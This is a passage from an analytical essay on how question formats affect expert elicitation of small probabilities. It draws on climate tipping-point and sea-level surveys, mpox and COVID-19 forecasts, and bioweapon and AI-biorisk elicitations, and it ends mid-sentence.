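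For a question with a single percentage box, the starting share is 50%. Under this model, someone who gives that share a weight of 10% will answer 5% if they believe the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million or 1 in a million, and 5.1% if they believe it is 1 in 1,000. I chose the weight, so the match with the survey's 5% isn't evidence of how respondents reached their answers. But a percentage question could produce a steady, plausible-looking median in this way that contains almost no information about people's beliefs. The "1 in X" form has no obvious equal share to start from.

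Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. This is only partly reassuring for unprecedented events, because specialists know a lot about viruses or machine learning but much less about how often they cause disasters.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose replacing the organisers' boxes with cut-off points that forecasters choose themselves, such as the number of deaths they think has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. This gets rid of partition dependence, but it turns the task into a fixed-probability question, the format that made people's ranges much too narrow in laboratory studies. For extreme events, ranges that narrow would leave out the outcomes the organisers want to know about. Giving different sets of boxes to random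 groups avoids this problem, and comparing the groups shows how strong partition dependence is.

### Logarithmic scales

On a linear scale from 0 to 100% that is ten centimetres long, everything below 1% falls within the first millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes such a scale, marked with both numbers and words, that its designers used with medical experts. They added "(almost)" to the words at the two ends to show where very small and very large probabilities belonged, but this does not help experts distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%.

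A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same length, so the distance from 0.001% to 0.01% is the same as from 10% to 100%. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) drew a linear scale with a magnifying glass over the part below 1%, which they marked logarithmically. Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020), in *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, cite the 2000 trial and a later one as evidence that, for chances below 1%, logarithmic scales are more valid, more reliable and easier to use than percentages and frequencies.

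Mol and colleagues then ran their own survey of 1,848 homeowners, using a logarithmic scale of how often a flood might come, in years, with a separate box for "never". They left out the legal safety standard, which an earlier survey had shown as a guide, because they wanted to know what people believed without it. Dikes in the area must withstand floods expected once in 1,250 or 2,000 years. Many homeowners put the chance of a flood much higher than the official figures. The survey didn't compare scales, so we can't tell whether a percentage box would have led to less accurate answers, but the logarithmic scale clearly didn't give people knowledge they lacked.

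The ends and middle of a logarithmic scale can also influence people's answers. The scale has no zero, so the organiser has to decide where it ends, and a line that stops at 1 in 10,000 suggests something different from one that stops at 1 in a billion. Someone who marks the middle to mean "no idea" gives an answer of 50% on an ordinary line, but 0.1% on a logarithmic line running from 1 in a million to 1. Some people also find these scales hard to read. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports interviews about ways of showing people their own risk, which suggested that a logarithmic ladder might be confusing and less trustworthy.

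### The mpox forecasts

Logarithmic scales are also common for quantities, such as the number of cases in an outbreak. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on the site Metaculus between May and July 2022. Some of the six questions used a logarithmic scale and others an ordinary one.

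Forecasts on the logarithmic questions scored better, especially two and three weeks ahead, but perhaps because forecasters stated far more uncertainty than they felt, without realising it. For example, a forecaster might draw a symmetrical bump on a logarithmic axis, centred on 1,000 cases, with an 80% chance of between 100 and 10,000. The forecaster may mean only that 1,000 is the best guess. If the bump is a normal curve, the same forecast on an ordinary axis peaks at about 40 cases and has a mean of about 5,000, because the upper half is stretched over thousands of cases and the lower half is squeezed into a few hundred.

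Most individual forecasters underestimated the outbreak, and the long upper tail helped their scores by putting some probability on the large numbers that came true. The same tail would have hurt their scores if the outbreak had died out. The ranges also didn't narrow as the deadline approached. One week before the deadline for the question about Canada, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 or fewer cases, although Canada had already reported 260 and a running total can't fall. Some of this was due to the entry form, because Metaculus doesn't let forecasters give any range a probability of zero. One participant complained that about 35% of the crowd's probability on one question was on impossible numbers.

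McAndrew and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the question, since nobody answered the same question on both scales. They call for a randomised trial to separate them.

### Testing the formats on known answers

Some experiments randomise the format and use small proportions that the experimenters know. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002) showed students screens of black and white dots, of which 0.01% to 1% were white. Some students estimated the proportion as a decimal and others as "1 in X". Since everybody saw the same dots, any difference between the groups had to come from how the students turned their impressions into numbers.

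Earlier studies of proportions above 1% found that people overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones. A standard model of this error replaces the true proportion p with pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ), where b is below 1. With b = 0.8, a true 25% becomes 29%, 1% becomes 2.5%, and 0.01% becomes 0.06%, so the relative error grows as p shrinks. Cohen and colleagues doubted that this pattern would simply continue below 1%. In five experiments, they found that people made errors in seeing the dots and further errors in translating amounts into numbers. They concluded that people link decimals and "1 in X" to different mental representations of amount. If so, asking experts to check their percentage by converting it into odds may not help much, because they can do the arithmetic without consulting their sense of how likely the event is.

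Avalanche services grade danger on five levels, and the chance of setting off an avalanche rises steeply from one to the next. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 320 users of the Scottish avalanche service's forecasts to estimate that chance for each level as a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100 or a number of days out of 100. All three groups used a slider that took only whole numbers.

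Percentage answers differed from those in both frequency formats at the lowest level and from those in the days format at the second, while the two frequency formats produced similar answers. The format therefore mattered most where the probabilities were smallest. Across all formats, the average answers for the five levels were 9, 24, 46, 66 and 84, close to the 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 that people would give if they spread the levels evenly along the slider. Only about one in ten respondents gave answers that rose more steeply with every level. The slider can't record a steep rise that starts far below 1%, but respondents didn't come near its lower limit anyway.

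Scotland's professional avalanche forecasters gave similar answers and also overestimated the chances. They have more experience of avalanches than anyone has of extinction, so expertise alone is unlikely to protect the experts in the XPT from the same error.

Even with better scales, forecasters need an incentive to be accurate about tiny probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on extreme risks, because errors in tiny probabilities barely change the Brier score. If an event happens, the Brier score is 2 for a forecaster who called it impossible and 1.996 for one who gave it 0.1%. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −6.9 for the forecaster who said 0.1%, −13.8 for one who said 0.0001% and minus infinity for one who said zero. They also recommend that forecasters break an event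 into a chain of conditional steps, each with a probability of ordinary size. Four steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 10,000, which nobody has to judge directly.

Morris set out the institute's plan to test skilled forecasters on such numbers. One part checks whether their judgements of very unlikely events contradict each other. Another puts them in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probabilities. Morris also suggested asking forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. These comparisons rely on putting risks in order, which is what people did best in the causes-of-death studies. Forecasters can also place extinction above or below lightning without writing a number, although their answers will still depend on which familiar risks the organisers choose.

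## Climate elicitations: ice sheets, ocean currents and tipping points

No scientist has observed an ice sheet collapse or a major ocean current shut down, and the physical models of both are incomplete. Climate researchers ask experts about these events, but their questions differ from those in the AI surveys. They usually tell the experts how much warming to assume. Some accept a range of probabilities as an answer, and others ask how large a change will be instead of how likely a collapse is.

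### Five tipping points

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, surveyed 52 scientists with an interactive computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a little more warming causes a disproportionate change. One of the five main events they asked about concerned the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south.

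| Event | What counts as the event | Gave probabilities | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC shutdown | Deep mixing stops for good in the Labrador Sea, and at least 80% less deep water crosses the Greenland–Scotland ridge | 16 | 6 |
| Loss of the Greenland ice sheet | Greenland becomes largely ice-free | 13 | 2 |
| Loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 | 1 |
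| Amazon dieback | At least half the rainforest becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 | 4 |
| El Niño shift | The Pacific moves to a lasting El Niño-like state | 10 | 4 |

An ice sheet takes centuries or longer to disappear, so the experts judged whether warming up to 2200 would trigger each event, meaning start it or make it inevitable. They did this separately for low (under 2°C above the temperature in 2000), medium (2–4°C) and high (over 4°C) warming.

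Conditioning on a scenario in this way separates what experts think about ice from what they think about emissions. Suppose two glaciologists agree that an ice sheet has a 5% chance of collapse under low warming, 20% under medium and 60% under high. One gives the three warming levels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so her overall chance of collapse is 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. The other gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, so his overall chance is 33%. If a survey collected only the overall chance, they would appear to disagree about ice sheets, although they disagree only about how much the planet will warm.

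The separation was incomplete. Each range covered many possible temperature paths, so an expert might be unsure because the physics is uncertain or because 2°C and 4°C have different effects. The ranges also stopped at 2200, but whether an ice sheet is doomed depends on later temperatures, which Kriegler and colleagues left to the experts. One expert thought people in 2200 could probably still prevent the loss of Greenland's ice however much the planet had warmed by then. He may have disagreed with his colleagues about the climate after 2200 rather than about ice.

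Experts could decline to give a probability, and they did so in 21% of cases. Nine of the 52 gave none at all. Four of those who declined on the AMOC thought it was inappropriate to ask for a probability, for reasons that included the event being "remote". If all four had answered zero, the average of the AMOC answers would have been a fifth lower. Letting people decline avoids collecting numbers they don't believe in, but it can exclude the people with the lowest estimates.

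### Answering with a range

The experts gave a lower and an upper probability for each event instead of a single number. In de Finetti's terms, these are betting prices. An expert who answers "between 2% and 20%" would pay up to 2p for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens, and would sell that ticket for 20p or more. At any price in between, she would neither buy nor sell. Someone with no idea at all would answer "between 0% and 100%" and refuse every bet.

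A range of this kind differs from being unsure which probability is right. If she thought 2% and 20% were equally likely to be correct, her expected payout would be 11p, so she should buy at 10p and sell at 12p like anyone whose probability is 11%. Kriegler and colleagues use this argument to show that a second layer of probabilities can't represent a person who has no fair price.

Many of the experts did not have a precise probability in mind. A third of their ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, and some covered nearly all of it. If such an expert had been asked for a single number in two equivalent forms, the two answers could have differed by 50 percentage points. This supports the view that large framing effects come from imprecise beliefs, although the ranges were wide partly because the instructions told experts to give conservative bounds.

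Kriegler and colleagues argue that a range also reduces the bias that comes from merely asking about an unlikely event, because an expert can express concern with an upper probability above zero and doubt with a lower probability of zero. Experts gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. They clearly understood the option, but these figures don't show how much bias it removed, because nobody asked a comparable group to answer the same questions with a single probability.

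The steps before the experts gave numbers may also have influenced those numbers. Each expert first said whether triggering the event was more likely than not triggering it, and then crossed out the verbal labels on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that didn't fit. On that scale, "likely" begins at 66%, so an expert who crossed out "likely" and everything above it had an upper bound of 66% before giving a number.

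### The chance of at least one

The best-known figures in the study are lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, which are 16% for medium warming and 56% for high warming. Kriegler and colleagues calculated them from the experts' answers about each event separately and about how one event would change the probability of another.

They used only the answers of the "core experts" on each event, mostly those who rated their own expertise highest. Weighting these experts equally gave lower bounds of 10%, 36% and 69% for low, medium and high warming. Each weight was then allowed to vary between zero and twice the equal share, and the weights that gave the lowest result were chosen. This amounts to averaging only the half of the experts who gave the lowest answers, and it reduced the bounds to 0%, 16% and 56%. Nearly all the upper bounds were close to 100%,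 so the full range for medium warming was 16% to about 100%.

Because the weights are cautious, the experts' own answers are unlikely to support a lower figure. But the weights don't correct for a bias that all the experts share, and combining five events magnifies such a bias. If five independent events each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 5%. If asking about each event raises the experts' estimate to 3%, the combined estimate rises to about 14%. Asking about the five events separately is also a form of unpacking, so a useful check would have been to ask some of the experts directly for the chance of at least one event.

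### Two questions for the same experts

For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading scientists in sessions that mostly lasted five to seven hours. They had spent two years refining a 60-page script. To counter anchoring and overconfidence, they asked first for the most extreme possible values, then for circumstances that might widen the range, and last for the best estimate.

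Zickfeld and colleagues asked about collapse in two ways. In one, the experts gave a full probability distribution for the percentage change in the AMOC's strength by 2100, assuming warming of 2.7°C or 4°C. The interviewers defined collapse as a loss of more than 90%, so the chance of collapse can be calculated from this distribution. In the other, the experts gave the probability that a collapse "will occur or will be irreversibly triggered" by 2100, for each amount of warming they thought possible.

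Three experts considered a collapse impossible within the century, and one didn't answer. For 2°C of warming, four experts gave a probability of at least 5%. For 4°C, three gave at least 40%. For 6°C, four gave at least 50%, including two who gave 90%.

Nine of the 11 experts who answered gave reasonably consistent answers to the two questions at 4°C. The other two assigned collapse a low probability in their distributions but a higher one when asked about it directly. These answers didn't necessarily contradict each other, because in 2100 the AMOC could have passed the point of no return and still be flowing. When Zickfeld and colleagues asked both experts to explain, one said he couldn't readily reconstruct his thinking and the other sent no corrections.

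The figure of nine out of 11 overstates the experts' consistency, because three of the nine thought a collapse impossible and so could easily give matching answers. Of the eight who gave it some chance, two gave answers that didn't match. The experts also answered both questions on the same day, so they could have adjusted the second answer to fit the first.

The interviews contain a clearer framing effect, unrelated to collapse. Each expert drew two curves of the AMOC's future strength, one for a scenario where carbon dioxide doubles and one where it quadruples. Carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year in both and takes about 70 years to double, so the curves should be identical for the first 70 years. Some experts drew a somewhat stronger weakening from the start for the quadrupling scenario. They weren't looking at their first curve when they drew the second. The differences were modest, and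 Zickfeld and colleagues treat them as an indication of how much error the curves contain.

Five of these 12 experts later took part in Kriegler and colleagues' survey. The two sets of AMOC answers roughly agree. Among the experts in the 2004 interviews who thought a shutdown possible, the probabilities ranged from 0% to 20% for low warming, 0% to 60% for medium and 5% to 95% for high. These ranges are so wide that almost any answers would roughly agree with them, and one study looked ahead to 2100 and the other to 2200.

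### Asking how much instead of whether

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, asked experts how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising the sea in 2100, but did not ask about collapse. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles in millimetres a year. Of the 26 leading ice-sheet experts invited in 2010, 14 responded, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012.

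Asking experts for quantiles avoids arguments over what counts as a collapse or a trigger. An expert who fears a collapse gives a high 95% quantile. But if ice-sheet experts are as overconfident on these fixed-probability questions as the people in the laboratory studies, their 95% quantiles will be too low, and planners care most about those.

Bamber and Aspinall combined the experts' answers for the three ice sheets and found a median contribution to sea-level rise of 5.4 millimetres a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 or more. Their headline figures were a median of 29 centimetres and a 95% quantile of 84 centimetres for the total rise from the three ice sheets between 2010 and 2100.

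Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, two Dutch climate scientists, reanalysed the answers in 2015. Their main objection was that nobody had asked the experts for that total. De Vries and van de Wal (2016) repeated the objection in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, arguing that readers took the figures for the experts' opinion although the figures depended heavily on steps that the analysts had added.

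To convert rates to totals, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would rise in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year, the experts' estimate for the recent past. At the median, the average rate is then (0.9 + 5.4) / 2 = 3.15 millimetres a year, which gives 28 centimetres over 90 years. The same calculation gives 83 centimetres at the 95% quantile. If the increase instead grew with the square of time, starting slowly and speeding up, the totals would fall to 22 and 58 centimetres. This path fits the experts' answers equally well, because the rates in 2100 are the same.

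Bamber and Aspinall also turned the three quantiles into a complete probability distribution. They used a lognormal, whose long upper tail suits a process that might accelerate uncontrollably. But a standard lognormal can't go below zero, and East Antarctica may gain ice and lower sea level. The analyst therefore has to shift the curve to start at a negative minimum, which the experts never gave.

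The choice of minimum affects the upper tail of the curve. Suppose, as an invented example, that the pooled quantiles for an ice sheet are 0, 2 and 12 millimetres a year. A shifted lognormal with a minimum of −0.5 passes through all three. With a minimum of −3, none does, and the best fit has a median of 3.1 and a 95% quantile of 10.6. When de Vries and van de Wal let the three quantiles determine the minimum for each ice sheet, the 95% quantile for the total rise was 117 centimetres. A minimum of −3 for every ice sheet gave about 70. The median hardly changed.

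*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, a 2017 study of Antarctica, fitted an ice-sheet model to expert judgements. The projections depended considerably on whether the analysts read those judgements as a uniform, beta or normal distribution, above all in the tails.

The analysts also had to decide how the ice sheets' rates are related. If each of three ice sheets has a 5% chance of a very high rate, the chance that all three have one is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 5% if very high rates always occur together. Bamber and Aspinall assumed a strong positive link between Greenland and West Antarctica and weak negative links between each of them and East Antarctica. They found that such choices barely changed the median but had some effect on the upper tail. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024)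 uses an ice-sheet elicitation to show that leaving out these links can make analysts underestimate extremes.

### The argument over disagreement

De Vries and van de Wal also objected that the published figures obscured how little the experts agreed, especially about the upper end. Bamber and Aspinall had used Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, in this case four. Only five of the 13 experts received more than negligible weight, which De Vries and van de Wal considered a small number for a result presented as expert opinion.

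Their own analysis weighted all the experts equally and reported the spread of their estimates at each quantile. This raised the median from 29 to 35 centimetres and lowered the 95% quantile from 84 to 53. The middle half of the experts' estimates of the 95% quantile ranged from 38 to 77 centimetres.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that their critics were wrong to say the weights involved the experts' ratings of their own expertise, because the analysis hadn't used those ratings. Bamber and colleagues also argued that the critics' new method was an unusual form of quantile averaging, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. When they tried quantile averaging on the test questions from 33 expert panels, including their own, its results were statistically inaccurate at the usual 5% level for 18 of the panels.

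Bamber and colleagues explained that their software could handle negative values when fitting the curve, without anyone setting the minimum by hand, and they accepted that other choices were possible. De Vries and van de Wal still couldn't see how the software did this. They also reported that they could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published tables, even the equally weighted ones, which should have been simple averages.

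The test on 33 panels is good evidence against the figure of 53 centimetres. So are the laboratory studies, which suggest that the experts' ranges needed widening. But a better way of weighting experts doesn't show how the rate of sea-level rise will change between now and 2100. The figure of 84 centimetres combines the experts' judgement about one year with the analysts' assumption about the other 89. Asking the experts for the total rise as well, as de Vries and van de Wal suggest, would have taken a few more minutes and tested that assumption.

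The weights also changed the average probability the experts gave that the recent ice loss reflected a long-term trend and not natural variation. With equal weights, it was about 60% in both years. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. The experts therefore appear to lean towards a trend under equal weighting, but under performance weighting they appear to lean against one in 2010 and neither way in 2012.

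### New format or new science

Other surveys did cover total sea-level rise from all causes. In *Expert assessment of sea-level rise by AD 2100 and AD 2300*, Horton, Rahmstorf and colleagues (2014) asked 90 scientists who had published on sea level for ranges under two scenarios, one with strong cuts in emissions and one with very high emissions. Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) repeated the survey with 106 experts. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) put new questions about ice sheets to a panel of 22 experts.

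| Survey | What it covers | Assumed warming or emissions | Result for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall, 2012 round | Ice sheets only | The experts' own expectations | Median 29 cm, 95% quantile 84 cm |
| Horton and colleagues, 2014 | All causes | Low emissions | 40–60 cm (middle two-thirds) |
| Horton and colleagues, 2014 | All causes | High emissions | 70–120 cm (middle two-thirds) |
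| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | Ice sheets only | 2°C | Median 26 cm, 95% quantile 81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | Ice sheets only | 5°C | Median 51 cm, 95% quantile 178 cm |
| Horton and colleagues, 2020 | All causes | Low emissions | 30–65 cm (middle two-thirds) |
| Horton and colleagues, 2020 | All causes | High emissions | 63–132 cm (middle two-thirds) |

The ice-sheet figures of 84 centimetres from 2012 and 81 from 2019 assume different amounts of warming, so their similarity doesn't show agreement. The 2012 panel expected about 3.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, halfway between the two cases in the later study. Averaging the results for those two cases gives a median of about 39 centimetres and a 95% quantile of about 130. On this rough comparison, the median rose by a third and the 95% quantile by half. New research on unstable ice may explain the rise, but the panel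 and the questions also changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Repeated surveys are much better for telling changes in expert opinion apart from effects of wording, because the format stays the same. In Bamber and Aspinall's second round, the upper limit for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while the central estimate barely changed. They interpret this as growing concern that part of the ice sheet could become unstable this century. The wording can't have caused the change, but one or two experts could have, because a few experts carried most of the weight.

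Horton and colleagues' repeat survey is stronger evidence. The forecasts of sea-level rise by 2100 were similar in both surveys, but under high emissions the middle two-thirds range for 2300 widened from 2–3 metres to 1.7–5.6 metres. In their written comments, experts cited new studies suggesting that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might collapse under their own weight. New research had made the experts less certain. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* describes a wider pattern of this kind, called "negative learning", in which assessments of future sea-level rise have moved apart as research has advanced.

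The surveys with different designs don't show an obvious format effect. Bamber and Aspinall added published estimates for glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater to their ice-sheet figures, and got a total sea-level rise of 62 centimetres for a scenario close to the warming their experts expected. This lies between Horton and colleagues' ranges for low and high emissions, as expected. But both teams gave the experts probabilities and asked for amounts of sea-level rise. Neither gave an amount, such as one metre, and asked for the chance of exceeding it. Switching between these two formats changed the AI forecasts a lot.

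Expert opinion on the AMOC is hard to track when the elicitation format changes completely. In June 2026, the organisers of a workshop surveyed its 61 expert participants, from 11 countries, straight afterwards. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it already has. They also agreed that the evidence for total collapses in the distant past is weaker than scientists once thought, and that statistical early-warning signals aren't yet reliable enough to use.

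All 12 experts expected a weakening in 2004 too, so opinion on that has not changed in 22 years. The weaker evidence for past collapses is a good reason to lower the probability of a future one. But experts who agree that a current will weaken could put the chance of collapse at 1% or at 50%, and only asking a new panel the 2004 questions would show which way opinion on collapse has moved.

### No random halves

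The evidence that format matters in these climate studies comes from inconsistencies within a few interviews and from reanalyses of one set of answers. None of the studies gave two formats to random halves of the same panel. The evidence is much weaker than that from the AI surveys, and it isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect.

Small panels are part of the reason. Suppose experts' probabilities typically differ from the average by a factor of ten in either direction, which is plausible for events like these. The typical answers of two groups of six experts would then often differ by a factor of four by chance, so a format effect would have to be about fourteenfold to stand out. With 90 experts, as in the first survey by Horton and colleagues, an effect of about two and a half times would be enough, so the large sea-level surveys could have tested for format effects.

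A small panel could still have each expert answer under both framings, some months apart and in random order. Each expert's answers would be compared only with their own, so the wide differences between experts would no longer matter. Bamber and Aspinall had a suitable panel in 2012, when they went back to the same 13 people after two years, but they asked the same questions again.

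## Pandemic and biological-attack elicitations

A biological attack that kills hundreds of thousands of people has no clear precedent, so experts have about as little evidence for estimating its probability as they do for the collapse of an ice sheet. Natural outbreaks, however, grow within weeks, so researchers who collected forecasts early in COVID-19 could soon compare them with what happened.

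### The chance of a large attack

In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous and ordered an analysis of their risks and benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, noted that this analysis first needed an estimate of how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security. They asked experts for the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years, using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds. The answers spread across nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

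An answer of 5% for ten years implies a yearly risk of about 0.5%. An answer of 50% implies about 7% a year, or a large attack roughly every 15 years. Some of this gap must be real disagreement about what terrorists and governments can do. Some may come from the term "large-scale", since one expert might picture hundreds of victims and another hundreds of thousands.

The ten years have now passed without a confirmed large attack. That is strong evidence against forecasts of near certainty, but it barely helps to distinguish among the others. An expert who said 5% gave this outcome a 95% chance, and an expert who said 50% gave it a 50% chance, so the evidence favours the first by only about two to one.

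In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts about attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and the headline result was a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examined the answers and found an unusually large number between 50% and 59%, which some experts may have given to mean that they had no idea.

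Asking for a number of attacks instead of a probability can also give a different impression of the risk. The XPT's organisers, for example, asked how many biological attacks would happen by 2050. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biological-risk expert expected 3.4 attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster expected two. For attacks that kill at least 100,000, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters' medians came to about 0.19. Yet the same experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, by 2100.

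Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to the particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The later date and the possibility of a laboratory accident could also explain part of the difference. But the form of the question probably contributed, since someone who thinks an event unlikely might naturally answer "zero" to "how many?" but "3%" to "how likely?".

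Estimates of extinction risk differ even more. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median of 2% for extinction through an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* calls these estimates highly subjective and probably unreliable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median for an engineered pathogen was 1% among biological-risk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median had been about ten times higher a few months earlier, before the tournament.

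### Early forecasts of COVID-19

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. They recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. All participants made four forecasts for the end of the year and gave a range for each, meant to have about a 75% chance of containing the true value.

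| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

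Well-calibrated groups would have had about 75% in both of the last two columns. The experts did much better than the public, but their ranges were still far too narrow. They did best on the UK death rate, for which researchers had already published early estimates.

The question format may have made the ranges narrower. Recchia and colleagues asked for a range with a stated probability, which is the fixed-probability format that produced overconfidence in the laboratory studies. They also asked for the best guess first, which tends to keep the low and high numbers close to it. The AMOC interviewers asked for the extremes first to avoid this. Because everyone in the COVID-19 survey answered in the same format, the results can't show how much a different one would have helped.

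Three of the four quantities are linked, because UK deaths equal UK infections times the UK death rate. This allows a rough check on coherence, although medians need not multiply exactly. Among the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, the median forecasts were 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per 1,000, which imply 24,000 deaths. Their median forecast for deaths was 25,000. These forecasts agree closely with each other, but infections turned out to be eight times as high and the death rate less than half as high. Because the quantities are linked, the survey also provides fewer than four independent tests.

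Other early surveys erred in the same direction. Sixteen days after a mid-March survey in Germany, deaths had passed its median forecast for the whole of 2020. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that UK health workers and the public both underestimated the pandemic that month, though health workers did so by less. Forecasts of deaths in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, however, were mostly too high, and only 37% of published ones came within 50% of the true number. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but they don't always underestimate epidemics.

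Results were more favourable in a US survey reported by McAndrew and Reich (2022) in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They surveyed infectious-disease modellers every week from February to May 2020, with about 19 taking part each time, and averaged their probabilities with equal weights (a "linear pool"). Each week the modellers forecast the number of confirmed US cases by that Sunday, and the pool's 90% range contained the true count in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, but perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would contain the true count all 13 times about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ is 0.25), so the record is compatible with good calibration.

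The pool was wide partly because the modellers disagreed, and many of their own ranges were too narrow. In the survey of 16–17 March, 18 modellers also forecast the number of cases by 29 March. For 15 of them, even their highest estimate was below the true figure of 139,061.

The format of the first eight surveys made such misses look worse. The modellers gave the "smallest, most likely and largest possible" number of cases, and the analysts turned each answer into a triangular distribution with no probability above the largest number. A modeller who meant "the largest number I would seriously expect" therefore appeared to have called any higher number impossible. In the last five surveys, the modellers gave probabilities for set ranges instead.

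Their accuracy improved, but mostly before the format changed. In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% below the true count, and in the other nine the average error was 2.5%. The organisers had begun giving weekly feedback on 9 March, and testing data were also improving.

On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the modellers' pooled forecast also gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 US deaths in 2020 and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The eventual count was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000.

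*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three other direct comparisons of human forecasters with models, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in both COVID-19 studies a combination of models predicted deaths better.

### Adding a condition

McAndrew and Reich also asked for forecasts under two policies. On 27 April, for example, the pooled forecast for Georgia in mid-May was 1,044 cases a day if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it didn't. Only one forecast in each pair can be checked against the outcome, and someone has to decide which. Georgia then extended its shelter order for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich counted this as not loosening, which put the forecast's error at 18%. If they had counted it as loosening, the error would have been 75%.

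In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a much larger set of conditional questions. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then estimated this probability again under each of 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

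| What the median expert assumed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A condition can raise an estimate for a good reason. If AI can do what a top virologist does, more people can make a dangerous virus. But merely mentioning a condition can also raise the estimate, because it gives respondents a way to imagine the disaster happening, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. A respondent who has just written 0.3% may also assume that the organisers wouldn't ask again unless the condition mattered. Adding one percentage point to that estimate more than quadruples it.

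A partial check is possible, because a person's plain estimate must be the weighted average of their conditional ones, as with the glaciologists' warming scenarios. If q is the probability that AI passes the virology test and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

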